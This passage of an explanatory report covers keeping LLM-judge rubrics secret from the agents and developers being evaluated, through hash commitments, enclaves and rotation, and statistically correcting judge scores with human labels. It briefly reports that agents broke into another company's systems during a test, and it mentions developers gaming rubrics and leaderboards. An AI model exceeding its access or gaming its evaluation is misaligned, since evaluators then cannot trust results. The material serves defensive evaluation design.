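| Running the grader outside the agent's environment | The people who set up the two systems | The rubric, if the agent finds a way across; hints in stored feedback |
| Private judge prompts | Everyone who can open the files, and the judge's maker if the evaluator rents the judge | Copies in logs, old public versions, what staff remember |
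| Hash commitment | The evaluator, to have really used the text it committed to | A short or predictable rubric, if the evaluator leaves out the random string |
| Release after the event | The organisers, until the release | Everything, once the event is over |
| Rotation | The evaluator, to write new versions that measure the same thing | Whatever the old and new versions have in common |
| Secure hardware | The chip makers, the cloud company and whoever checks the software | Whatever the results reveal; anything a flaw in the chip or software exposes |

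### Keeping the rubric out of the agent's reach

The agent should work in an environment that holds only the tools and records it needs for the task. After its final action, a separate program copies the episode to another machine, where the judge runs with its own passwords. Even if the refund agent searched every file it can open, it would not find the rubric.

An agent can learn the criteria without breaking into anything if someone carelessly saves the judge's explanations to a log that the agent can read in its next episode. Internet access also needs limits, because the agents in the incident that METR investigated got into another company's systems during a test.

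An evaluator can hide the judge prompt from developers and the public by publishing the rest of the benchmark's code without the prompt files. This takes almost no effort, but everyone with access to the files has to keep them secret. It also gives outsiders a new reason for suspicion, because the evaluator could rewrite a private rubric after seeing the scores to help a favoured agent.

### Committing to a rubric before scoring

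A *hash commitment* lets outsiders check that nobody rewrote the rubric, even though they couldn't see it in advance. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used public standard SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has publicly found two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

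The shop could commit to its refund rubric like this:

1. It writes the rubric, R, and has a computer generate a random string, r, of exactly 32 bytes.
2. It joins the two and computes c = SHA-256(r ‖ R), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. Before any agent runs, it publishes c somewhere that records the date and that the shop can't edit.
4. It scores the agents with R, keeping both r and R secret.
5. It publishes r and R. Anyone can now join them, compute the fingerprint and compare it with c.

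The random string r stops people from testing guesses. Suppose a developer has worked out the wording of the four refund criteria but not their weights, which are whole numbers from −5 to +5, excluding zero. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible sets of weights. If the shop had published SHA-256(R) alone, the developer could compute all 10,000 fingerprints in under a second and see which one matched. With r in front, the developer would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

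The length of the random string r must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the shop could later claim that the rubric's first criterion was really the end of r, and the fingerprint would still match. The shop must also either publish only one commitment or reveal every rubric it committed to. If it published fingerprints of ten rubrics, it could wait for the scores and reveal only the rubric that gave the ranking it wanted.

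When the fingerprint matches, outsiders know that R is the text the shop had on the date of the commitment. A bad rubric would match too, even if it had no check for earlier refunds or took five points off for greeting the customer. The match also doesn't prove that the shop scored with R. To check that, outsiders need the episodes and the same judge, so that they can rerun the scoring and see whether the results are roughly the same.

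Hashed records of human review have the same limit, since a hash can show that nobody edited a record later but not that the record was true when it was written. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a study of how researchers test the security of AI agents, two reviewers assessed 96 requests without knowing which model or defence was involved, and agreed on all 96. The researchers locked the records with hashes. They also state that no outsider verified who the reviewers were, whether they were independent or whether they had used AI, so readers have only the researchers' word on all three.

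### InvisibleBench: private prompts with public hashes

GiveCare, which runs InvisibleBench, has documented the benchmark's sealed judge prompts unusually well. InvisibleBench tests whether AI systems that support people caring for relatives make mistakes such as overlooking signs that a carer is suicidal or giving medical advice they shouldn't. It scores conversations rather than agents with tools.

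Madad (2025) released the judge prompts for *InvisibleBench* along with the test scenarios and code. GiveCare later made the prompts private to prevent gaming. It now publishes what the benchmark scores and why in its *InvisibleBench Scoring Rubric*, but not the exact prompts, thresholds or weights. Anyone who saved the 2025 prompts still has them, so the new prompts are secret only where they differ.

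GiveCare's *Judge Validation Manifest* describes three LLM judges. The safety judge decides whether a system failed a person in crisis. The compliance judge looks for diagnoses, prescribing and false claims about what the system is qualified to do. The "regard" judge rates the quality of the conversation, including its warmth. For every scored result, the software records a SHA-256 hash of the judge's prompt template, so readers can check whether two runs used the same template by comparing their hashes.

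GiveCare computes the hash before the program fills in the template, so the hash stays the same when a test conversation changes. The hash also doesn't cover the judge model, its settings, or the code that turns its answers into a score. If GiveCare switched to a stricter judge model, the verdicts could change while the hash stayed the same. Matching hashes therefore let outsiders verify only that two runs used the same template, although according to the manifest they verify that the runs used "the same judges". Even this depends on GiveCare's software having recorded the right hash, since outsiders can't recompute it until GiveCare reveals the text.

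An evaluator could fix part of this by hashing one file that lists everything that affects the score: the template, the exact model version, its settings, the weights, the pass mark and the scoring code. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company might still change the model without changing its name. The evaluator can check for such changes by having the judge rescore the same few episodes every week.

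GiveCare's policy requires it to remeasure a judge's accuracy after any change to the hash, and the old figures don't carry over. This is a good rule because small edits can shift verdicts unnoticed. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) made natural-looking changes to rubrics that passed validation on one set of cases but cut the judge's accuracy on another by up to 27.9%. A change of judge model should trigger new measurements too, since Peng and colleagues found that an instruction that helps one model can make another perform worse.

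To measure accuracy, GiveCare compared the judges with labels for 60 conversations. A language model drafted the labels, two people made separate passes, and GiveCare then resolved the conflicts. The safety and compliance judges matched all 60 labels. However, few of the conversations were failures, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If a judge gets n out of n cases right, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

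0.025^(1/n)

| Judge | Failures caught | Lower end of the interval | Passes recognised | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 of 4 | 40% | 56 of 56 | 94% |
| Compliance | 11 of 11 | 72% | 49 of 49 | 93% |

A safety judge that missed six in ten failures would still catch all four in the test about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). A judge would have to catch 36 out of 36 failures to raise the lower end of the confidence interval to 90%. Missing a failure is the worse error here because it could mean approving a system that ignores a suicidal carer, and the test gives little evidence of how often the judge would miss one.

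The regard judge failed validation because it gave a pass so often that its agreement with the labels was too weak. GiveCare warns readers to be cautious about small gaps on the leaderboard. Each leaderboard row shows the regard judge's hash, while the hashes for the two validated judges appear only in the detailed results.

GiveCare has since archived this scoring system and now uses 48 separate checks, some of them simple text rules and others based on language models. The manifest lists three that have reached the required agreement with human experts (a kappa of at least 0.65). The others use cautious thresholds until GiveCare has calibrated them. The new test sets are better designed, each with 40 conversations that include 10 clear failures and 10 cases meant to fool a superficial check. One of the three validated checks, for missed hints that a person wishes to die, matched every human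 label. It caught all of the failures, of which there were at least 10, so the lower end of the interval for its detection rate is 69% or more, compared with 40% for the old safety judge.

### The company behind the judge can read the rubric

Most evaluators use an API to send requests to another company's judge model. Each request includes the whole judge prompt, so an evaluator that scores 2,160 episodes this way sends its sealed rubric to the judge's developer at least 2,160 times.

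In the 2025 version of InvisibleBench, Madad used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. One of the four models tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic made both the judge and one of the tested models. The prompts were public at the time, so this didn't expose anything secret. If they had been private, the same arrangement would have sent the criteria to OpenRouter and to Anthropic, which had an interest in the result.

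In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare giving private test questions to an AI model with giving students a confidential school exam. Students remember little of the exam afterwards, but the tested model's provider receives the full text with every call and can store it or accidentally include it in training data. A judge prompt reveals more than a test question because it contains the question, the answer and the marking criteria.

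Companies can agree by contract not to keep logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such agreements have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential, but notes that they depend on trust and don't rule out accidental leaks. Using a judge from a company that makes none of the tested agents removes the most obvious motive for misusing the rubric, but such a judge may be hard to find when a few companies make most of the strongest models.

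The safest option is to run a judge with freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the evaluator's own computers. This may reduce accuracy, since small open models did worst on coding episodes in Peng and colleagues' benchmark. A larger open model may do better but needs more expensive hardware. A modest open judge with specific criteria might be good enough for the shop's short refund episodes. The shop could check this by comparing the judge's decisions with its staff's labels.

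### Opening the seal after the event

An evaluator can also plan to reveal the secret. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam for AI models, similar to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers publish a syllabus with the rules, the limits on time and tool use, and how they will combine scores. They keep the problems and even the problem types secret, so that developers have to prepare broadly.

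People outside the organising team propose tasks, each with a scoring plan, and a small committee selects and edits them. The committee then freezes the tasks and scoring code, encrypts them in one archive and publishes the archive's hash. Developers must freeze their models before the organisers reveal any tasks. The organisers run every model with the same software and publish the results, then release the tasks and code so that anyone can check them.

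Freezing the models is as important as hiding the tasks. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that one provider tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the best. At the Olympiad, the developer would submit one version before seeing the tasks, so it could still test many versions privately, but not on those tasks.

Cruz and Aji support hidden tasks with evidence from school mathematics. When researchers wrote new problems to match a well-known public set, some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new ones. This supports hiding the questions, but not necessarily hiding a rubric. Cruz and Aji also prefer tasks that a program can check, and say that LLM judges should not be the only authority. A decision with no answer key is therefore harder to fit into their format than a mathematics problem.

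The organisers have to be honest until the release. Cruz and Aji want separate groups to set the rules, write the tasks, run the models and write the report, so that no group controls everything. Task authors couldn't enter models in the same round unless strict barriers separated the two roles. If someone found a bug in the scoring code, the organisers would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

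Nobody has run such an event, and Cruz and Aji say their proposal needs a pilot. They admit that if the set of tasks is small, the ranking could depend on which skills the committee happened to include. They also acknowledge that a developer that supplies its model through an API could change it during the event, so they would report those results separately from results for models the organisers run themselves.

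Releasing everything also means the organisers need new material for every event. This schedule could work for a shop that tests its refund agent once a year, but not for one that scores live conversations every day, because it would still be using the rubric when its release was due.

### Replacing a rubric before it wears out

Rotation means replacing secret material from time to time, so that leaks and the hints that scores gradually reveal stop being useful. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps a reserve of unused prompts for this purpose. Truong and colleagues argue that hidden material always needs this kind of maintenance.

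Test questions are easier to rotate than rubrics. The shop can invent a new customer with a broken toaster every week, but a fair rubric has to follow from the refund policy, which doesn't change. Every version must check whether the agent read the delivery date and looked for earlier refunds. The shop can vary the anchors, the weights and the evidence required, but a developer who has seen one version will know most of what matters in the next. That knowledge does little harm if the rubric is sound, as explained in the previous section.

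A new rubric also breaks the comparison with old scores. If the agent's average falls from 0.80 to 0.74 in the month the shop changes its rubric, either the agent got worse or the new rubric is stricter. The shop can find out by scoring the same n episodes with both versions and taking the average difference. The margin of error is about

2s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between an episode's two scores. If s is 0.2, 100 episodes give a margin of 0.04, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.06. With 25 episodes the margin is 0.08, and the shop couldn't tell.

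### Public design and private content

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's *content* private and publishing its *design*. The content is the material that produces scores: the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches and the method of combining the results. The design is the definition of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does measure it.

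Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps its questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. NIST also tests face recognition on images that the vendors never see, and publishes its protocols and detailed reports on errors. Stanford's HELM is more open. It publishes nearly everything, which risks its questions ending up in training data, but withholds some medical items to protect patients.

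Truong and colleagues count the method of combining results as content because of Chatbot Arena. Its users constantly supply new prompts, so nobody can memorise them, but everyone knows the formula that turns votes into ratings. Truong and colleagues argue that developers can therefore aim for a high rating instead of a better model. They would hide the aggregation rule as well, whereas Cruz and Aji would announce it in the syllabus. Hiding the rule makes gaming harder, but it also makes it easier for the evaluator to choose weights that favour a friend. With a hash commitment to the weights, an evaluator could hide them during the test but not change them.

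It is hard to say which half a rubric belongs to. Truong and colleagues list "scoring criteria" among the parts of the design that should be public, but put the rule for judging an answer, and its thresholds, in the private content. A rubric contains both. The most natural way to divide the shop's rubric would be to publish the subjects of the criteria and keep the details secret:

| Public | Private |
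|---|---|
| The refund policy | The test claims |
| What the shop scores: checks made, ruling, clarity | The anchors and the exact judge prompt |
| How often the judge gives false passes and false fails | The labelled episodes behind those figures |
| Who wrote the rubric and who pays them | The weights and the pass mark, until the shop retires them |

InvisibleBench is already close to this arrangement. The recommendation has not been tested directly. Truong and colleagues support it with case studies and economic models of how people respond to hidden incentives, none of which compares the same benchmark with and without the split. They also acknowledge two opposing views. Some researchers would publish everything, because any hidden part can conceal bias, and deal with leaks by constantly adding new tests. Others would hide nearly everything, because models can memorise whatever is public,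 and they consider an accurate score more important than reproducibility.

### Double-blind evaluation on secure hardware

An outside evaluator who tests a company's model has to send the questions to the company or obtain a copy of the model. Companies almost never hand over the weights of their best models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners tried a third way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as keeping the evaluation inside a cryptographic "box".

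The box is a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who don't trust each other can use one. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes all the software inside it and signs the hash with a key derived from that secret. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it agreed to. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions only after these checks. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

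Each party may also want to hide some of its program code from the other. It can black out parts of the code, as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts only call functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so neither party can use hidden code to copy the other's secrets.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, ran this evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own private prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software that managed the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. OpenMined had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic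 and the British AI Security Institute, but only with a public model and public data.

The pilot did not test whether an enclave can protect a grading prompt. In principle an enclave could, because the design lets an evaluator bring hidden scoring code, which could include a judge prompt. In AVERI's run, however, the staff decrypted the model's outputs and graded them themselves. Their grading criteria were safe from Google because the staff didn't have to give them to any outside model, not because of the enclave. Isaac and colleagues promise only that Google can't see the test prompts and that the evaluator can't see the model's weights.

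To seal a judge prompt this way, the evaluator would also have to run the judge inside the enclave, which is simplest with an open model. If the evaluator took the outputs out of the enclave and sent them to a judge hosted by its developer, the rubric would leak to that developer. Agents are harder to evaluate this way because they need tools. The enclave protects secrets by preventing data from leaving, so the shop would have to put a simulated order system inside it instead of connecting the agent to the real one.

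Running the judge inside an enclave would also give outsiders evidence that the evaluator used the rubric it had committed to, which a hash commitment alone does not provide. The enclave's signed hash can cover the judge model, the prompt and the scoring code together, and it identifies software that actually ran. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a similar prototype that lets users verify that the model they are using is the one that passed an audit.

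Both parties still have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker. An enclave normally fails only if those two work together to break it, or if someone finds a flaw in the chip or the software. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model being tested, and its services signed and checked the report on what software was running. Trask and colleagues disclose this and two other weaknesses. The operating system's code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly to check its hash. Some of Gemini's code also couldn't be inspected and wasn't on the approved list, because rewriting it would have taken too long. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The guarantee was therefore weaker than the design allows, though probably still stronger than a promise not to keep logs.

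Nvidia's measurements show that the encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on a single processor, but larger models would need many enclaves working together.

### Reviewers who know the rubric

Secure hardware can't protect what a person has read. If each reviewer has a probability p of revealing the rubric in a given year, and they act independently, the probability that at least one of k reviewers does so is

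1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the rubric, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three reviewers and 33% with forty. A larger pool therefore gives a steadier average but makes a leak more likely. Even a partial description, such as "they take off a lot if it doesn't open the order record", is enough for a developer to exploit.

The usual protections are contracts and limits on access. Companies wrote the AILuminate prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and most members of the working groups that defined the hazards never received the prompts. A contract discourages leaks and may allow the evaluator to claim damages, but it can't make a leaked rubric secret again. It is better to limit what each person can reveal. One group of reviewers could score only the checks and another only the ruling, so no reviewer would know the whole rubric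 or its weights. Reviewers should also work on the evaluator's own system, where they can't easily copy text or paste it into a chatbot.

Reviewers who also work for a developer pose the greatest risk of leaking the rubric. Companies that collect human feedback often sell training data and evaluations to the same clients, so one person may both write example answers for a model and score it. They could unintentionally pass on the criteria by writing the kind of answer that the rubric rewards. The evaluator should ask reviewers about their other work and exclude anyone who has recently written training data for a tested agent.

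The evaluator could also trace leaks by adding a different false criterion to each reviewer's copy of the rubric. One reviewer's copy of the shop's rubric might include "repeats the order number in the last sentence", which the scoring program ignores. If one developer's agents suddenly start repeating the order number, that reviewer's copy has probably leaked. This works only if the developer doesn't realise the criterion is false.

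An evaluator can keep reviewers from revealing the sealed rubric by giving them the public refund policy instead. The test cases are then the only secret they could reveal. Their scores may vary more, because each reviewer has to decide what counts as a proper check.

### What secrecy costs

Mistakes in a rubric last longer when few people can read it. Cruz and Aji give an example from a public benchmark of school mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original questions, but after other researchers corrected the benchmark, Llama had eight times as many errors as Claude. The researchers could correct it because they could read the questions. Sealing a rubric prevents developers from exploiting its faults, but it also prevents outsiders from reporting them. An evaluator can pay a few independent experts to look for faults under a confidentiality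 agreement, and publish how often the judge errs on labelled cases. Neither is as thorough as public criticism, but public criticism of a rubric still in use would also show developers its faults.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to notice. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that Scale AI has sold services to OpenAI and Cohere while ranking their models on its private leaderboard. A company in that position could favour its clients deliberately, but the post argues that it could also do so in good faith. The post tested this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and a new model was trained on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the new models' responses to about 800 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that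 model 39.1% of the time.

Neither simulated company had put test questions into the training data, so the gap came from shared taste. However, these were language models comparing work that resembled their own, which they are known to favour. Human staff might show more or less of this bias. The post proposes that private evaluators publish their financial interests and separate the staff who sell training data from those who evaluate, as banks do with departments whose interests conflict. AVERI goes further. MINT Research reports that it took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses money from the leading AI companies, though several of them, including Google DeepMind, give it free use of their models.

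A developer also can't easily contest a score without knowing what the agent did wrong. Suppose the shop's judge fails an agent for paying a claim on day 30, and the developer believes the policy allows it. The evaluator could explain the verdict and quote the relevant line of the episode, as InvisibleBench's 2025 design did for every score, but each explanation reveals something about the criteria. An independent person could instead read the rubric and the episode and report only whether the verdict stands. Cruz and Aji include an appeals process in their proposal because they expect most disputes to be about unusual cases and scoring bugs. Appeals take time and money, so an evaluator might limit how many each developer can make.

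Finally, other researchers can't fully repeat the measurement. GiveCare suggests that they run InvisibleBench with their own judge prompts and compare the differences between models, but warns that the scores will differ. If the models rank the same under both sets of prompts, that is useful evidence for the ranking, and perhaps better than an exact repetition, which would also repeat any mistake in the rubric. Nobody outside GiveCare can tell which prompts are at fault if the rankings differ.

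*CapBencher* is a method that lets a benchmark's makers publish a test and still detect leaks. They change each question so that it has several equally correct answers, then choose one at random as the official answer. If each question has two correct answers, a model that hasn't seen the official ones would match them only half the time on average. A model that matched 65 out of 100 would be very suspicious, since chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in 500 attempts. The method needs questions with known answers, so it doesn't work for decisions about refunds or investments that people can only judge with a rubric.

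For those decisions, setting an end date for the rubric's secrecy is the most practical way to allow replication. The shop could promise at the start to publish each rubric a year after retiring it, along with the judge's settings and a sample of episodes with the customers' details removed. Researchers could then try to reproduce the old scores and find mistakes that may also affect the current version. Developers could also learn something about the current version from the old rubric, so the shop would have to decide how much of it to reuse.

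## Combining LLM judges with human reviewers

Human reviewers can usually score only some episodes, so the basic way to combine them with an LLM judge is to have the judge score every episode and the reviewers score a random sample. Comparing the two sets of verdicts on the sample shows how often the judge gives false passes and false fails, and the evaluator can use those error rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate.

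In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the judge's verdicts. The paper lists this as a weakness because it pulls their labels towards the judge's. A second LLM is not a substitute for human reviewers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used one in place of a planned second human pass, and warns that it may fail in the same ways as the judges it was checking.

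### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction needs two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of good episodes that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad episodes that it fails, with the human label deciding which episodes are good. The judge's pass rate is then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests in medicine:

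true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting an observed rate for a classifier's errors works well when the correction's denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is close to 1. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, a classifier that looked for similar pairs of review items had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The denominator was 0.839, so an error of one point in the observed rate became an error of about 1.2 points in the corrected rate.

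The main judge in Im's customer-service study is a much worse case. A rule that passes every episode would agree with the human labels on task correctness 56.8% of the time, so people must have passed 56.8% of episodes. Together with the judge's false passes (39.9% of all episodes) and false fails (1.8%), this gives the following picture per 1,000 episodes:

| | Humans passed | Humans failed | Total |
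|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed** | 550 | 399 | 949 |
| **Judge failed** | 18 | 33 | 51 |
| **Total** | 568 | 432 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 550/568 ≈ 0.968 and the specificity is 33/432 ≈ 0.076, so the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is about 0.045. Dividing by it multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by about 22.

With the judge's estimated pass rate of 94.9%, the formula necessarily gives 56.8%, because all the numbers come from the same table. But 94.9% is an estimate from the 120 labelled episodes. The judge passed 2,065 of all 2,160 episodes, or 95.6%, for which the formula gives 72.5%. A difference of 0.7 points in the judge's pass rate changes the corrected rate by almost 16 points.

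Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the corrected score is more precise than the average of the human labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854, even in the easiest case, a true pass rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

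### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the judge by subtraction instead of division. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate of a mean as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

where p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the episodes without human labels, m is the number of labelled episodes, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the human's verdicts on labelled episode j (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail).

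Suppose the shop's judge passes 72% of the month's refund episodes. In a random sample of 200 others, the judge passes 140 and the reviewers pass 126. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 7 points too high, so PPI subtracts 7 points from 72% and estimates 65%. The reviewers' labels alone would have given 63%. The estimates differ because the judge passed only 70% of the sample, compared with 72% elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average, and PPI adjusts for that.

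If the judge has scored very many episodes, PPI is more precise than the human sample alone when

false-pass rate + false-fail rate − (judge's pass rate − true pass rate)² < θ(1 − θ)

with both error rates taken as shares of all episodes. The left side is the variance of the judge's errors and the right side is the variance of the human labels. For Im's main judge, the left side is 0.272 and the right side 0.245, so adding the judge makes the estimate worse.

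A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = (human pass rate in the sample) + λ × (judge's pass rate elsewhere − judge's pass rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human sample, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If the correlation between them is ρ and the judge has scored very many episodes, using its verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ².

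The next table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to three judges, all at a true pass rate of 56.8%. It shows how many labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 human labels without a judge. The first two judges are from Im's study, and the third is invented.

| Judge | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (sensitivity 0.97, specificity 0.08) | about 9,800 | 111 | 99 |
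| gpt-5.6 Sol without the policy (0.77, 0.70) | 364 | 107 | 78 |
| Invented judge (0.95, 0.90) | 37 | 29 | 27 |

The small judge saves 1% of the human labels. Sol saves about a fifth, but only with PPI++. The invented judge would save nearly three quarters, which may be unrealistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can save more than half the labels unless the judge is better at the task than the model it evaluates.

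Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because PPI gives wrong estimates if the labelled episodes have a different true pass rate from the rest. Rogan–Gladen still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The shop would therefore use PPI++ when its labels come from a random sample of this month's episodes. It would use Rogan–Gladen only when the judge is good and the labels come from elsewhere, such as a test set in which half the refunds are deliberately bad.

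### Intervals, and comparisons between agents

A corrected score is uncertain both because the judge scored a limited number of episodes and because people labelled even fewer. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true pass rates where its false passes and false fails cancelled out. The corrected intervals can be wide, though. They spanned 18 to 27 points on Chatbot Arena, where Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the human labels for the correction.

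The method can fail when samples are very small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Perfect scores on a few cases, like those of GiveCare's safety judge, also call for caution. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for their uncertainty by simulating 200,000 plausible combinations of sensitivity, specificity and pass rate, instead of treating an estimated sensitivity of 1 as certain. Its corrected interval for the difference between two test conditions included zero, so the study drops the headline claim.

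Comparing agents is even riskier if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one agent and applies them to another. Suppose the shop's old refund agent is right 70% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on its episodes. The new agent is right 66% of the time, but it writes more reassuring messages, and the judge's specificity on its episodes is 0.60.

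| | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the old agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70% | 72.5% | 70% |
| New agent | 66% | 76.3% | 75% |

The correction is exactly right for the old agent and makes a worse agent look five points better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting a judge's scores reversed the ranking of two small models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With one judge and the same error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The formula's denominator was 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and the interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

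Fiedler recommends that anyone reporting judge-based scores say whether and how they corrected the scores, and whether the compared models shared one set of human labels. Reports should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and say what the intervals cover. If the correction's denominator is small or differs much between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favorable result.

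### Which episodes should people read?

A random audit helps with the estimate, but it is an inefficient way to find and correct individual mistakes. The common alternative is *escalation*, in which people, or sometimes a stronger judge, review only the uncertain episodes. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in agents, collects three verdicts on each episode and flags it for human review if the verdicts differ or if the average confidence behind the winning verdict is below 0.8. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three different judges, sends their disagreements to GPT-6 Astra, and does not recheck unanimous verdicts.

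However, a judge can be consistently wrong. If the shop escalated only the episodes on which a judge like Im's main one gave inconsistent verdicts, human reviewers would see about 2% of episodes, while the judge would wrongly pass about 40%.

Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. On average the judges were right 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have an error rate e and their errors have correlation r, then

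both are wrong with probability e² + r × e(1 − e)

If two LLM judges each make errors on 8% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. They disagree on another 6.5%. Sending only the disagreements to human reviewers would therefore miss about 60% of each judge's errors, because the other judge makes the same ones.

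Adding judges has little effect. The usual formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, a figure called n_eff. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Hossain and colleagues caution that n_eff measures independent information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

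Some of these shared "errors" may reflect questionable human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) showed three LLM judges 84 cases where a cheap scoring model was confident and wrong. The judges repeated the model's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. But the human raters had been unanimous on only 5 of the 72 non-medical cases. The physicians had all agreed on the 12 medical cases, so questionable labels are a less likely explanation for the judges' errors there.

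In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model regraded 40 proofs on which three LLM judges agreed with one another but not with the human grader, and it agreed with the judges on 18. This doesn't show that the human grades were wrong, because the stronger model may make the same mistakes as the judges. But a second person should review such cases before the evaluator counts them as judge errors.

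Escalating by a single judge's confidence raises a different problem, choosing the threshold. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fast, cheap judges scored every item and passed the ones they were unsure about to a stronger judge. Accuracy was 1.5 to 5 points higher than when the same number of items were escalated at random. But on one benchmark, the items used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the rest. The system escalated only 16% of items, and its accuracy was 17 points below the stronger judge's.

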